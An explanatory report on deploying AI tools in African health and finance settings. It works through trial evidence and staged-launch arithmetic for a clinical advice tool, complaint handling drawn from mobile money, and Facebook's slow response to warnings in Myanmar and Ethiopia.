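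The adjustment also accounted for differences between clinicians, so that one busy clinician with many failures couldn't dominate the result. The article doesn't report the number of failures in each group at each clinic, so it is unclear which of these differences reversed the direction.

The adjusted figure is probably the better guide because it accounts for where patients were treated. But a finding that reverses after adjustment is fragile, so a deployer should ask for both figures. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that wasn't statistically significant. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that slightly more patients in the group with the tool had a treatment failure.

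### How many patients a trial needs

Let p₁ be the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² patients.

The difference is squared, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. For this reason, Agweyu and colleagues planned for 1.5 times as many patients, with about 90 per clinician. They also assumed they would lose touch with 10% of patients. The table uses the same assumptions.

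| Difference to detect, per 1,000 patients | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failures fall from 20 to 10 | about 7,700 |
| Treatment failures fall from 20 to 15 | about 36,000 |
| Treatment failures rise from 20 to 22 | about 269,000 |
| Hospital admissions and deaths fall from 3.5 to 2.45 | about 141,000 |

The researchers designed the trial for the first row, with a target of 9,000. They were looking for a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians are free to ignore.

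Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. He probably meant a difference in hospital admissions and deaths, since the article puts the number needed for such rare events above 100,000. On the assumptions above, his figure fits a fall of about 30%. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

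A study of 139,000 patients would be hard for a small network but feasible for one with 1,000 clinics. The larger network would see that many patients in two days if its clinics were as busy as Penda's, and in three weeks if they were a tenth as busy. Horizon 1000 can't start everywhere at once, so some clinics will have to wait. If the partners chose the order by lottery, the waiting clinics would be a fair comparison group, and patients would wait no longer on average. Phoning the patients would be the main expense.

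### A decision with invented odds

Suppose a ministry could offer a tool like AI Consult to 100,000 patients a month. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients and a 20% chance that it causes 2. These odds are invented but plausible. Someone with no prior opinion could read Penda's adjusted result as about a 93% chance of some benefit, and a lower figure is reasonable for other clinics because they have less coaching and worse internet connections. With the ministry's odds, a full launch would prevent 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 200 = 360 treatment failures a month on average.

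Now suppose nobody has tried the tool in the language it has to work in. The ministry thinks it is equally likely to help or harm, and that any harm would be 10 extra failures per 1,000. The sum becomes 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −250, so a full launch would add 250 failures a month on average.

A common compromise is a staged launch, here to 5% of patients for six months.

| Average over six months | Odds of 80 to 20 | Even odds |
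|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 2,160 failures prevented | 1,500 added |
| Launch to 5% | 108 prevented | 75 added |
| Effect of choosing 5% | 2,052 fewer prevented | 1,425 fewer added |

The ministry gives up those 2,052 prevented failures to learn whether the tool works. If the staged launch settles that question, the ministry will launch fully only if the tool works, which prevents an average of 0.8 × 500 = 400 failures a month, just 40 more than launching without knowing. Making up 2,052 failures at 40 a month takes more than four years, and nobody will still be using the same model by then. At even odds the staged launch is clearly worthwhile, because the ministry accepts 75 added failures but avoids a launch it should never make and instead prevents an average of 250 failures a month.

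The staged launch may not settle the question. It reaches 30,000 patients, but if each clinician sees about 330 a month, only 15 clinicians treat them, or 2,000 patients each. If outcomes among one clinician's patients are as similar as Agweyu and colleagues allowed for, the number of patients needed rises by a factor of 1.5 when each clinician has 90 patients, and by a factor of about 12 when each has 2,000. Even if the ministry also followed every patient treated without the tool, the margin of error would be about 5.7 failures per 1,000 patients, which is more than the benefit it hopes to find. About one time in nine, the ministry would mistake a tool that causes 2 failures per 1,000 for one that prevents 5, or the reverse. It could still recognise a tool that causes 10 per 1,000.

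Giving the tool to a random half of the clinicians for two months works better. Each group would have 150 clinicians and 100,000 patients, which reduces the margin to 2.7 per 1,000. At odds of 80 to 20, this gives up 360 prevented failures instead of 2,052. The ministry could phone a random 200 patients per clinician, or 60,000 instead of all 200,000, and the margin would widen only to about 3.3 per 1,000.

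In the worst case, where the tool causes 10 failures per 1,000, a 50% launch would harm 1,000 people in two months, compared with 300 in six months of the 5% launch. It therefore makes sense to start with a very small group, look for gross failures, and then move quickly to 50%.

The decision depends on how likely the system is to succeed, and a deployer who has already bought it will tend to rate its chances highly. An outsider with no stake in the launch should also estimate those chances before anyone sees results.

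### The options

| Option | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch | Similar clinics have shown a benefit, and the worst case is mild | Leaves no comparison group, so nobody can measure the effect |
| Staged launch | There is real doubt, and the deployer can follow patients | Loses much of the benefit if it is too small or too slow |
| Fewer functions | The worrying failures come from one task or language | Users may take the missing task to a consumer chatbot |
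| Human review | Reviewers have time and know enough to disagree | Reviewers may ignore good advice or pass bad advice |
| Waiting | A particular result or repair is due on a known date | Can go on for years if nobody sets that date |

A clinic chatbot could answer questions about vaccination and opening hours but refer every question about an infant's dose to a nurse, or offer advice only in the languages it has passed tests in. AI Consult is also limited in what it does, as it comments on a clinician's plan but never interacts with patients.

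Human review does not fully resolve safety concerns, though deployers often act as if it does. Penda's clinicians had the final word on everything, which surely stopped some bad advice. But the panel thought they had responded wrongly to most of the red alerts it examined, even though nearly all the advice was sound. Review also takes time, and Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour. Community health workers, whom Rwanda wants to equip next, generally have much less training than clinical officers and would find it harder to spot a plausible mistake. Deployers therefore can't assume that these workers would match Penda's safety record.

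### Conditions for widening and stopping

A board of outsiders could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. It met early, after the first 1,000 patients, and received a report of every serious adverse event within 48 hours of the researchers learning of it. The trial had no formal rule for stopping once the benefit was clear enough. Agweyu and colleagues justify this by saying that the tool only advises clinicians.

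An ordinary launch has no such board unless the deployer creates one. For the ministry's tool, the conditions might be these.

| Stage | Widen if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, 3,000 visits | Local doctors find no dangerous advice | Dangerous advice recurs for one illness or language |
| 1,000 patients, phoned on days 3 and 14 | The board links no serious event to the tool | The board links a death or hospital admission to the tool |
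| Half the clinicians, chosen by lot, for two months | The results rule out more than 1 extra failure per 1,000 | The best estimate is more than 3 extra failures per 1,000 |
| All but 5% of clinicians | The system is already as wide as it should get | Patients of the clinicians without the tool do clearly better |

The exact numbers are debatable, but the deployer has to write them down before using the tool with the first patient, because it is easy to explain away a disappointing result afterwards. If the third stage ends between the two limits, the ministry should decide openly whether a small, uncertain benefit is worth the price of the tool.

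Stopping a deployment should require less evidence than expanding it, because a mistaken pause lasts weeks while an unnoticed harm can last for years. But the board shouldn't test the results every few days, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing the accumulating results five times at the usual 5% significance level raises that chance to about 14%. The board can instead test them on two or three dates fixed in advance, and review individual deaths and hospital admissions separately as they happen.

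Keeping 5% of clinicians without the tool will seem unfair once it appears to work, so the group could rotate every few months so that the same clinicians don't always go without it. For the reasons above, comparisons with this group would not reliably detect small effects, but they might reveal a large failure after an update. When the developer replaces the model, the new one should also go through shadow mode and the 1,000 patients. A busy network can complete both steps in a few weeks.

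### When a pilot has become permanent

Some pilots never end. The contract rolls over, staff get used to the system, and a year later everyone depends on something that nobody decided to keep. A funder can usually see this coming:

- The pilot has no end date, or its end date has passed without a meeting.
- Progress reports count clinics reached and messages sent, and no longer mention patients' health.
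- The clinicians without the tool have received it, so there is nobody left to compare with.
- The follow-up calls have stopped because the evaluation money ran out, while the software subscription continues.
- The developer has changed the model and nobody repeated the tests.
- Nobody can name the person who could switch the system off, or describe how a clinic would work the next morning.

Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring AI Consult to health systems around the world. Although the trial couldn't confirm a benefit, expanding is defensible because the tool is cheap and there is no sign of serious harm. Each health ministry still has to decide for itself, knowing the chances of benefit and harm.

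OpenAI calls Horizon 1000 a pilot but gives it a target of 1,000 clinics. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) puts the word "pilot" in quotation marks. The announcement says success will be judged by what "meaningfully improves care", but it gives no measure, threshold or date. It also doesn't say whether the programme would expand to other countries if patients in Rwanda's first clinics did no better.

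## Collecting complaints where no regulator does, with the lessons of mobile money

Even after a careful launch, a parent whose baby got a wrong dose or a trader whose loan application failed needs somewhere to report it. People have little experience collecting such complaints about AI, but they have nearly twenty years of experience with mobile money, which also spread through countries that had no office ready to take its customers' complaints.

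### How mobile money works and spread

With mobile money, a phone number serves as an account number. The customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who sends the same amount of electronic money to the customer's phone. To pay someone, the customer opens a menu, types the recipient's number and the amount, and confirms with a PIN. The recipient gets a text message and can collect the cash from another agent. This works on the cheapest phones and requires no bank account.

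Kenya's M-PESA, run by the phone company Safaricom, started in March 2007. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) reports that within ten years of the launch, 96% of Kenyan households had at least one mobile money user, and the country had 110,000 agents but only 2,700 cash machines. By the end of 2015, people in 93 countries could use similar services.

Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start without a law on mobile payments, and detailed regulations, including consumer rules, followed only in 2014. *Doing Digital Finance Right* reviewed the risks customers faced, drawing on consumer research in 16 countries. CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion based at the World Bank, published it in June 2015, eight years after M-PESA started.

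### What people gained

Mobile money lets relatives send help quickly. When Kenyan households suffered a serious setback, consumption fell by 7% among those that didn't use mobile money and didn't change among those that did. The Gates Foundation's *Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* summarises this finding from earlier work by Suri and Jack. The foundation has funded research in this field and promotes the technology.

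In a 2016 study, Suri and Jack made the larger claim that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty. They compared the 2014 consumption of households that gained many mobile money agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with that of households in the same area that gained few or none. Among households headed by women, those with six new agents nearby had an extreme poverty rate about 9 percentage points lower than those with none.

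In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) object that Suri and Jack's study had no control group, that agents may open where people are richer, and that the study ignores failed businesses, lost trade among competitors and rising debt. Some of this is unfair, because households with few new agents nearby are a comparison group, and Suri and Jack checked that the early spread of agents was unrelated to how well off households had been before. Failed businesses also affect the result, because a family whose shop closes consumes less.

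The objection about competitors is stronger. If a woman near an agent opens a stall and takes customers from a neighbour further away, the comparison shows a gain even though the area as a whole is no richer. 35% of the households outside Nairobi had also dropped out by 2014, so the national figure of 194,000 is based on about 1,600 households. When Suri and Jack measured growth in consumption instead of its level, only households headed by women gained.

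*The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households* reports more modest effects from a randomised experiment in northern Uganda, in which 168 areas received a mobile money agent in 2017 and 163 did not. A year later, in places far from a bank, 47% of households with access to an agent had very low food security, compared with 63% of the others. Twice as many people worked for themselves outside farming. The researchers found no effect on savings or poverty, though a year is a short time for either to change.

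Mobile money probably helps families through bad times, but its effect on long-term poverty is less certain. If the regulator had held M-PESA back until the 2014 regulations, those benefits would have come seven years later.

### The failures, and who noticed them

| Failure | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Agents charge more than the official fee | Customers suspected it, and researchers measured it with test customers | In Ghana, about eight years after launch |
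| Fraudsters pose as company staff or as someone who sent money by mistake | Victims, usually once the money had gone | Hours or days for the victim, years for reliable national figures |
| Money goes to the wrong number | The sender | Often minutes |
| Instant loans have unclear prices | Kenya's competition authority | About four years after the main product, M-Shwari, appeared in 2012 |
| Lenders blacklist people over tiny debts | Borrowers who couldn't get another loan | The central bank acted in 2020, after more than seven years |

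The best recent figures come from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research non-profit that interviewed about 1,000 users in markets in Uganda and about 1,000 in markets in Kenya. Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* and *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*. Half of those interviewed lived in big cities, a far higher share than among users nationally, so the percentages don't describe either country as a whole.

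| In the past 12 months, unless stated | Uganda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tried to defraud them | 61% | 70% |
| Lost money to fraud | 9% | 14% |
| Median loss in the latest fraud | $22 | $19 |
| Ever sent money to a wrong number (payment users) | 27% | 80% |
| Repaid a mobile loan late or not at all (loan users) | 45% | 55% |
| Suffered harassment by debt collectors (borrowers) | 22% | 33% |

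In Uganda, 58% of those who had sent money to a wrong number never got it back. The Kenyan report gives this share as 68% in one place and 32% in another. The two figures add up to 100%, so one is presumably the share who did recover their money.

Fraudsters also fake wrong transfers. In Uganda, they call a stranger, say they have sent money by mistake and ask for a refund. CONSENT, a local consumer group, called this scam a major issue in PML Daily's *Mobile money complaints surge in Uganda, report finds* (2024). Other fraudsters pretend to be customer care. CGAP's *Fraud in Digital Finance* describes a CGAP employee who nearly believed a caller because the number was saved in her phone as her bank's.

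### Divided regulators and late rules

One scam can involve a SIM card registered to someone else, a text message, a mobile money account and an agent who pays out the cash. The telecommunications regulator can act on the SIM card and the central bank on the account, but neither sees the whole scam. In Uganda, 36% of the people IPA interviewed used a SIM card registered to someone else. CGAP's *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* (2026) collects more than 50 attempts to deal with fraud, some more successful than others. They include shared intelligence and telecom security standards, which a central bank can't impose alone.

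Complaints can also reach the wrong regulator. In 2019 and 2020, Uganda's telecommunications regulator received more than 200,000 complaints a month from phone companies. Customers of the two largest companies complained more about mobile money, a financial service, than about anything else.

In Kenya, the gap was wider for lending apps, because many lenders were neither banks nor phone companies and needed no licence from the central bank. The competition authority intervened first, requiring in late 2016 that customers see the price on their phone before they confirm a transaction. Borrowers then knew more about what small M-Shwari loans cost, according to CGAP's *Kenya’s Rules on Mobile Money Price Transparency Are Paying Off*. The rule didn't cover the fee for withdrawing cash from an agent.

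Blacklisting took longer to fix. A borrower who missed a payment on a debt of a few dollars could be listed by a credit bureau, which could block later loans. In April 2020 the central bank barred unregulated lenders from reporting to the bureaus and stopped the listing of debts under 1,000 shillings, about $8 at 2025 exchange rates. Its regulations of March 2022 required digital lenders to get a licence and disclose their prices, and banned threats and calls to a borrower's contacts.

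It is hard to tell how much the 2022 rules achieved. Three years later, a third of the Kenyan borrowers in IPA's survey said debt collectors had harassed them within the past year, so the rules didn't end harassment. We can't tell whether it fell without a matching figure from before 2022. The survey also covers bank loans such as M-Shwari, which fall under banking law rather than the digital lending regulations. When interviewers asked what happens to people who default, most borrowers didn't mention a credit bureau listing, so many would not have known to complain about one.

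### What test customers found

Overcharging by agents was hard to measure because customers often didn't know the official fee. In Ghana, the companies that set the fees trained their agents but didn't check what the agents charged. The economist Francis Annan first sent test customers to agents in six poor communities, in a pilot he described in his 2017 working paper *Fraud on Mobile Financial Markets*.

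Annan then ran a randomised trial in 130 rural markets, published as *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (2025). Agents overcharged in 22% of the 663 transactions made by local residents trained as test customers. Customers believed the figure was 59%, according to J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*.

The trial divided the markets into four groups of 31 to 35 markets each. In one group, researchers told customers the official prices for common transactions, and told agents that customers now knew them. In another, they explained how to report an agent and gave out a toll-free phone number. A third group got both, and the last got neither. Across the three groups that received information, overcharging fell by 21 percentage points from a base of 29%. It also fell by 15 points among agents in the same markets who had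 received no information. Customers' use of mobile money rose most in the group that got both.

Those results suggest that a complaints number can deter misconduct before many people call it, as long as agents know that customers have the number and can recognise a wrong price. The programme cost about $4 a person. IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition to Improve Services* reports that bringing new, competing agents into villages halved misconduct in a separate Ghanaian trial.

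IPA used test customers on a larger scale in 2023, when they made 4,648 visits in three countries. It recruited ordinary users, half of them women in each market, who lived near the agents and had them make real transactions. Agents overcharged in 0.3% of transactions in Tanzania, 1.1% in Bangladesh and 12.1% in Uganda, as Adams, Annan and colleagues (2025) report in *Transaction Cost Index*. In Uganda the rate was 15% in rural areas and 10% in towns. Before the first round of this research, experts had guessed an average of 32%, but the actual figure was 10%, according to IPA's *Two Years of Measuring the Real Costs of Digital Financial Services*.

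The choice of task can affect test results more than the choice of tester. For *Hidden Fees Highlighted by Hidden Researchers* (2024), Chawla, Fujii and colleagues had both volunteers and professionals test mobile money agents in Uganda. The volunteers were overcharged in about 50% of transactions and the professionals in about 53%, both four times the 2023 figure. The tests included opening accounts and sending money, for which agents usually earn no commission and often invent a fee. A test of an AI service therefore has to report results separately for each task and weight each result by how often real users do that task.

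### Why few complaints can mean many problems

In *Leveraging customer complaints data to monitor consumer protection in mobile services*, Bird, Longman and Mazer (2021) examined nearly four million complaints that Uganda's phone companies had sent to the regulator from January 2019 to August 2020.

| Company | Share of the market | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 17% |
| 2 | 44% | 62% |
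| 3 | 5% | 21% |

Company 3 reported about 13 times as many complaints per subscriber as company 1. But a separate IPA survey found that customers of companies 1 and 2 were equally likely to have problems and equally likely to contact the company about them, so company 1's low complaint rate in this table doesn't show that it gave the best service. Company 2 solved more of its customers' problems (47% against 32%), though that difference could be due to chance.

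Bird and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the companies counted different things. Company 3 had labelled only 35% of its records "complaints", and the rest were inquiries and other calls. Company 1 may have filtered out such calls before sending its data. One company used more than 18,000 categories, many of them spelling variants of each other.

Complaints also fell sharply during Uganda's first Covid lockdown, although 48% of users said they used mobile money more than before. Messages to financial companies' customer care on Twitter and Facebook increased at the same time, so the companies were probably answering fewer calls. By August 2020, company 3's monthly complaint count had fallen by 98%. At another company, fraud complaints almost tripled between April and July, a rise that the total alone would not have shown.

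Most people with a problem don't complain through a formal channel. In IPA's 2020 survey of Ugandan users, 79% had experienced at least one common problem, 39% of those had used a formal channel, and 40% of those who used one got a solution. Bird and colleagues conclude that 12% of people with a problem resolved it this way, but the correct figure is about 16%, because 12% is the share of all users.

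In 2025, among Ugandan mobile money users whom an agent had overcharged, 53% thought the company should compensate them, 18% knew how to ask and 4% asked. For comparison, the median reporting rate for drug reactions was about 6%. Complaining also cost some people more than they had lost. Nearly a fifth of Ugandans who sought redress paid for airtime or travel, spending $4.32 on average, while those who lost money through poor service lost $2.32 on average.

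The records are still useful for locating a fault. Failed bill payments made up more than half of company 2's mobile money complaints but only 2% of company 1's, although customers could pay the same bills through both. That difference is large enough to justify checking company 2's payment system, regardless of how each company defines a complaint.

### A complaints procedure for an AI service

The procedure below applies these lessons to the clinic chatbot. The evidence for it comes from payments, so a deployer should try it in a few clinics during the staged launch and change what doesn't work.

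1. Name one person in the country who receives every complaint, and put that person's name and number on the wall of each clinic. The recipient forwards cases to the health ministry, the telecommunications regulator or the developer, so that parents don't have to work out which office is responsible. A funder could pay a university or a consumer group such as CONSENT to do this.
2. Keep the channel separate from whoever provides the service. Mobile money companies expect agents to help customers with problems, but few people will report an agent to that same agent. A parent may be just as reluctant to tell a nurse that the clinic's chatbot was wrong.
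3. Make it free and usable by voice on a basic phone. Nearly half of the Ugandans IPA interviewed didn't use a smartphone, so a feedback button in an app would miss them. Callers can ring and hang up, and the line then rings back at its own expense. Poorer Ugandans were more likely to complain in person, so there should also be a desk somewhere other than the clinic.
4. Answer in the languages the chatbot uses, with a person. A model that misunderstands a regional language will also misunderstand complaints in it.
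5. Record the caller's own words before choosing a category. Ask what the person wanted to know, what answer they got, what they did next and what happened. Callers shouldn't have to show that AI was involved.
6. Don't require identity papers or a SIM card in the caller's own name. Many people share phones, so a text message in reply shouldn't mention an illness.
7. Protect callers from impostors. Give each caller a code word that staff must repeat when they ring again, because a familiar number proves little. Staff should never ask for a PIN or a payment, and the posters should say so.

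Test customers should check both the chatbot and the complaints line. When IPA's researchers phoned mobile money companies with ordinary questions, 7 of 25 went unanswered. Each month, local speakers can put the pre-launch test questions to the chatbot again, typing some and speaking others. Other testers can report an invented problem to the complaints line. Whoever receives the reports should know that such tests happen, but should be told that a report is a test only when it is about to reach a doctor or an official.

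### Counting and publishing

A count of complaints means little without the number of users and an independent estimate of how many had a problem. The deployer can get that estimate by phoning a random sample of users each quarter.

| In one quarter | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints | 40 | 5 |
| Complaints per 1,000 users | 4 | 0.5 |
| Users phoned at random | 400 | 400 |
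| Users phoned who had a problem | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated users with a problem, per 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of problems that led to a complaint | 8% | 0.5% |

South has an eighth as many complaints as North but twice as many problems. With 400 calls in each district, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The manager in North may deserve credit for the 40 complaints, and the recipient should find out why people in South don't call.

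The deployer should publish all of these rows every quarter, in the local languages, along with the test results, the time taken to resolve cases and the changes made. Publishing only the complaints would have made company 2 in Uganda look worst, although it may have solved the most problems. A bonus for reducing complaints would be even worse, because staff can meet that target by relabelling complaints as inquiries or answering the phone less often.

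A few details can identify someone in a small village, so the deployer should combine data from places with few users before publishing it and give the recipient the full version.

Breaking complaints down by sex, age, language and place shows which groups aren't calling. Among people in Uganda who had lost money, men were more likely than women to seek redress, and Bird and colleagues recommend new ways to reach women and rural customers. If women make up 70% of a maternal health chatbot's users but only 30% of its complainants, the deployer should phone more women before judging how well it works for them.

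### When the customer can't see the failure

A mobile money customer who sends $20 to the wrong number can see that the money has gone, but a parent may not notice when a chatbot confidently gives the wrong dose. Most children with a fever get better anyway, so bad advice will often seem to have worked. A child can also get worse after good advice. Parents will therefore fail to report many wrong answers and will complain about some correct ones.

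Even with money, customers struggle to judge whether a charge is correct when they don't know what it should be. In Ghana, they thought overcharging was more than twice as common as it was. In Uganda, about a third of people who had noticed an unexplained fee on their account never found out the reason.

Annan's trial gave customers the official prices, and a clinic can do something similar for the most dangerous questions. A printed card by the door could show paracetamol doses by weight for the syrups that local shops sell, with the complaints number underneath. A parent could then check the chatbot's answer against the card before giving the medicine. Most questions can't have a card, because people use a chatbot when they have no other answer to hand. For those questions, the deployer still has to sample conversations and phone users.

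A rejected borrower has even less information, since the lender may not mention that software made the decision. The lender can use a short voice message to tell each rejected applicant that it did, what the main reason was, and how to ask a person to review the decision. The applicant can then at least recognise a wrong reason, such as a debt they have already repaid. An applicant whom the model rates too low because its training data included few market traders would still not notice the error, so the lender has to compare groups of applicants itself.

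Test customers can also check fees more easily than advice. A mobile money fee has one correct amount, which any tester can look up. Clinicians have to judge medical answers, and testers have to ask each question several times because a chatbot may answer it differently the next day.

A complaint about a payment can lead to a refund, but by the time a parent reports a wrong dose, the child has usually taken it. The call may still help that child if the complaint line connects the parent to a nurse immediately, so its staff need a clinician on call at all hours.

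## Acting on early warnings, with the lessons of social media

A caller to a complaints line usually reports harm that one person has already suffered. Nurses, researchers and aid workers sometimes notice earlier that a system endangers many people, and they warn the company that runs it. Facebook received such warnings about Myanmar from 2013, and about Ethiopia before and during the civil war that began in 2020. Many of these warnings reached staff who couldn't read the posts or change the product.

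### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's people used the internet. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies the next year, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription. Phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and for many people it became the only site they visited, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

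Myanmar already had a history of religious violence. In June 2012, riots between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, killed at least 80 people. Aela Callan, a filmmaker studying online hate speech about that conflict, took her concerns to Facebook's headquarters in California in November 2013. She met the vice president for communications and public policy, who put her in touch with a project to extend internet access and with two officials, one of whom worked with civil-society groups. Callan said none of them could deal with the actual problem.

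In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. That year activists and company staff used a private Facebook group to discuss dangerous posts. One member reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation, and Facebook replied that the photograph broke no rules. The activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the member had reported the photograph but not the comment above it.

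The government also had trouble reporting posts to Facebook. In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. Officials couldn't reach the company at first and briefly blocked the site. Facebook later agreed to take their reports by email, but Chris Tun, the consultant who helped arrange this, said officials had to translate the posts into English themselves.

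In the spring of 2015, two outsiders each spoke to about a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters about how people were using the site to spread hatred of Muslims. One of them, the technology entrepreneur David Madden, left thinking the company would act.

| Date | Reviewers for Burmese posts | Active users | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | About 1.8 million |
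| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | About 300,000 |

The last row covers only the contractor's staff in Kuala Lumpur. Facebook also had three Burmese speakers in Dublin that April.

Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week each, and more to cover illness and leave. In 2015 Facebook could barely have kept one Burmese speaker on duty at all times for all of Myanmar.

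In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts in Myanmar, and the army responded with a campaign that drove about 700,000 people out of the country. Facebook translated its reporting menus into Burmese only in late April and early May 2018, according to The Guardian's *Facebook struggling to end hate speech in Myanmar, investigation finds* (2018). Until then, anyone reporting a Burmese post had to do it in English.

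Software didn't fill the gap, because it worked poorly with the fonts that many Burmese sites used. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill every Muslim in the country into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." When Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that Facebook's systems had caught inflammatory messages the previous September, six Myanmar organisations replied that they had caught the messages themselves, and he apologised.

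As evidence of progress, Facebook later reported that its own searches had found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% at the end of 2017. But this figure covers only the hate speech Facebook removed, so it could rise even if most hate speech stayed up. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims still online, some of them six years old.

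### How much harm the platform caused

In 2018 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. That November Facebook published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

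Neither conclusion establishes how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, and the UN mission asked for an independent examination of that question. The clashes of 2012 displaced 140,000 people when hardly anyone in the country was online. The army carried out much of the violence in 2017, and soldiers act on orders regardless of what spreads on social media. The case for Facebook's influence is stronger for mob violence such as the Mandalay riots, although the rumour behind them also spread in other ways.

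A court would have to decide this question before awarding damages. The company could have removed posts calling for murder without deciding it, because its own rules already banned them.

Adding reviewers didn't fully solve the problem. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese that called for violence against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before publication. This suggests that Facebook would have approved at least two thirds of such advertisements at the time. Its checks on ordinary posts may have been better or worse.

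### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war between the government and Tigrayan forces, a Facebook post falsely linked him to the Tigrayan side. Posts also gave his home address, and one told readers to "drink his blood", according to *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026). His son Abrham Meareg says he repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's online form. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, gunmen followed the professor home and shot him. Eight days later, Facebook told Abrham that the posts broke its rules.

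Facebook took about a month to reply. If it had reached the same decision in the first week, it would have taken the posts down while the professor was alive. Nobody can be sure this would have saved him, since the killers might already have known where he lived. Abrham says the killers quoted Facebook posts to defend what they did, but no trial has tested his account.

Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia at the time, covering three of the country's 86 languages, according to Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports Abrham's lawsuit. The coverage was better than three out of 86 sounds, because a few languages account for most of what Ethiopians post. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has said that it can catch harmful content in four of the most widely spoken languages, including Amharic.

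The posts about Meareg were probably in Amharic, so gaps in language coverage may not explain the delay, but a shortage of moderators might. With 25 moderators, about five can be on duty at any hour, or one or two for each language, in a country at war. In the mid-2022 advertising test, Facebook approved all 12 violent Amharic advertisements that Global Witness and Foxglove submitted, which also points to a problem beyond language coverage.

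Nearly a year before the war in Ethiopia, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, David Kaye, urged social media companies to set up rapid channels through which Ethiopian civil society could report dangerous posts. Facebook had a "trusted partner" programme for local organisations, but Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, recounts one Ethiopian partner's claim that staff answered a warning by saying they were not "arbiters of truth". Citing internal documents, Gathimba also argues that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing posts because removal would have lowered its user engagement figures. Her article is an opinion piece, and Meta disputes the claim that it neglected Ethiopia.

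Facebook's own moderators raised concerns too, but an Amnesty International representative quoted in OkayAfrica's *Can Facebook Be Held Responsible for Violence in Africa?* said the company gave them no meaningful response.

### Four years in the Kenyan courts

Facebook's moderators for the region worked in Nairobi for the contractor Sama. On 14 December 2022, Abrham Meareg sued Meta there with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher who had also been the target of false posts, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want Meta to change its algorithms, demote incitement and hire enough moderators for eastern and southern Africa, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). They also want an apology and a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims.

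It took until April 2023 to settle how to deliver the court papers to Meta. The claimants couldn't find an address for the company in Kenya, so the court let them serve it in California (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). That September, Meta asked the court to strike out the case, arguing that it had no employees in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service required disputes to go to American courts. The judge was due to rule in January 2025 but postponed the decision to April (Foxglove, *Postponed*, 2025).

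On 3 April 2025, Justice L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya refused to strike out *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*. He held that a Kenyan court could consider what moderators in Kenya had done, or failed to do, even if the effects were felt abroad. He also certified the case for a bench of at least three judges because it raised new questions of public importance. He did not decide whether Meta was at fault. The ruling came 841 days after the claimants filed, and Meta appealed.

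In October 2026 the Court of Appeal had still not ruled on jurisdiction. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on a narrower matter, Meta's objection to new evidence that the claimants wanted to add. By that date the case was almost four years old, and no court had heard the main claim. Neither side appears to have published the outcome of the hearing.

Meta also faces two Kenyan suits by former moderators, who allege human trafficking, unfair dismissal and poor mental health care. The first began in May 2022. The employment court was due to rule in February 2026 but postponed its decisions without giving a new date, according to Capital FM (2026).

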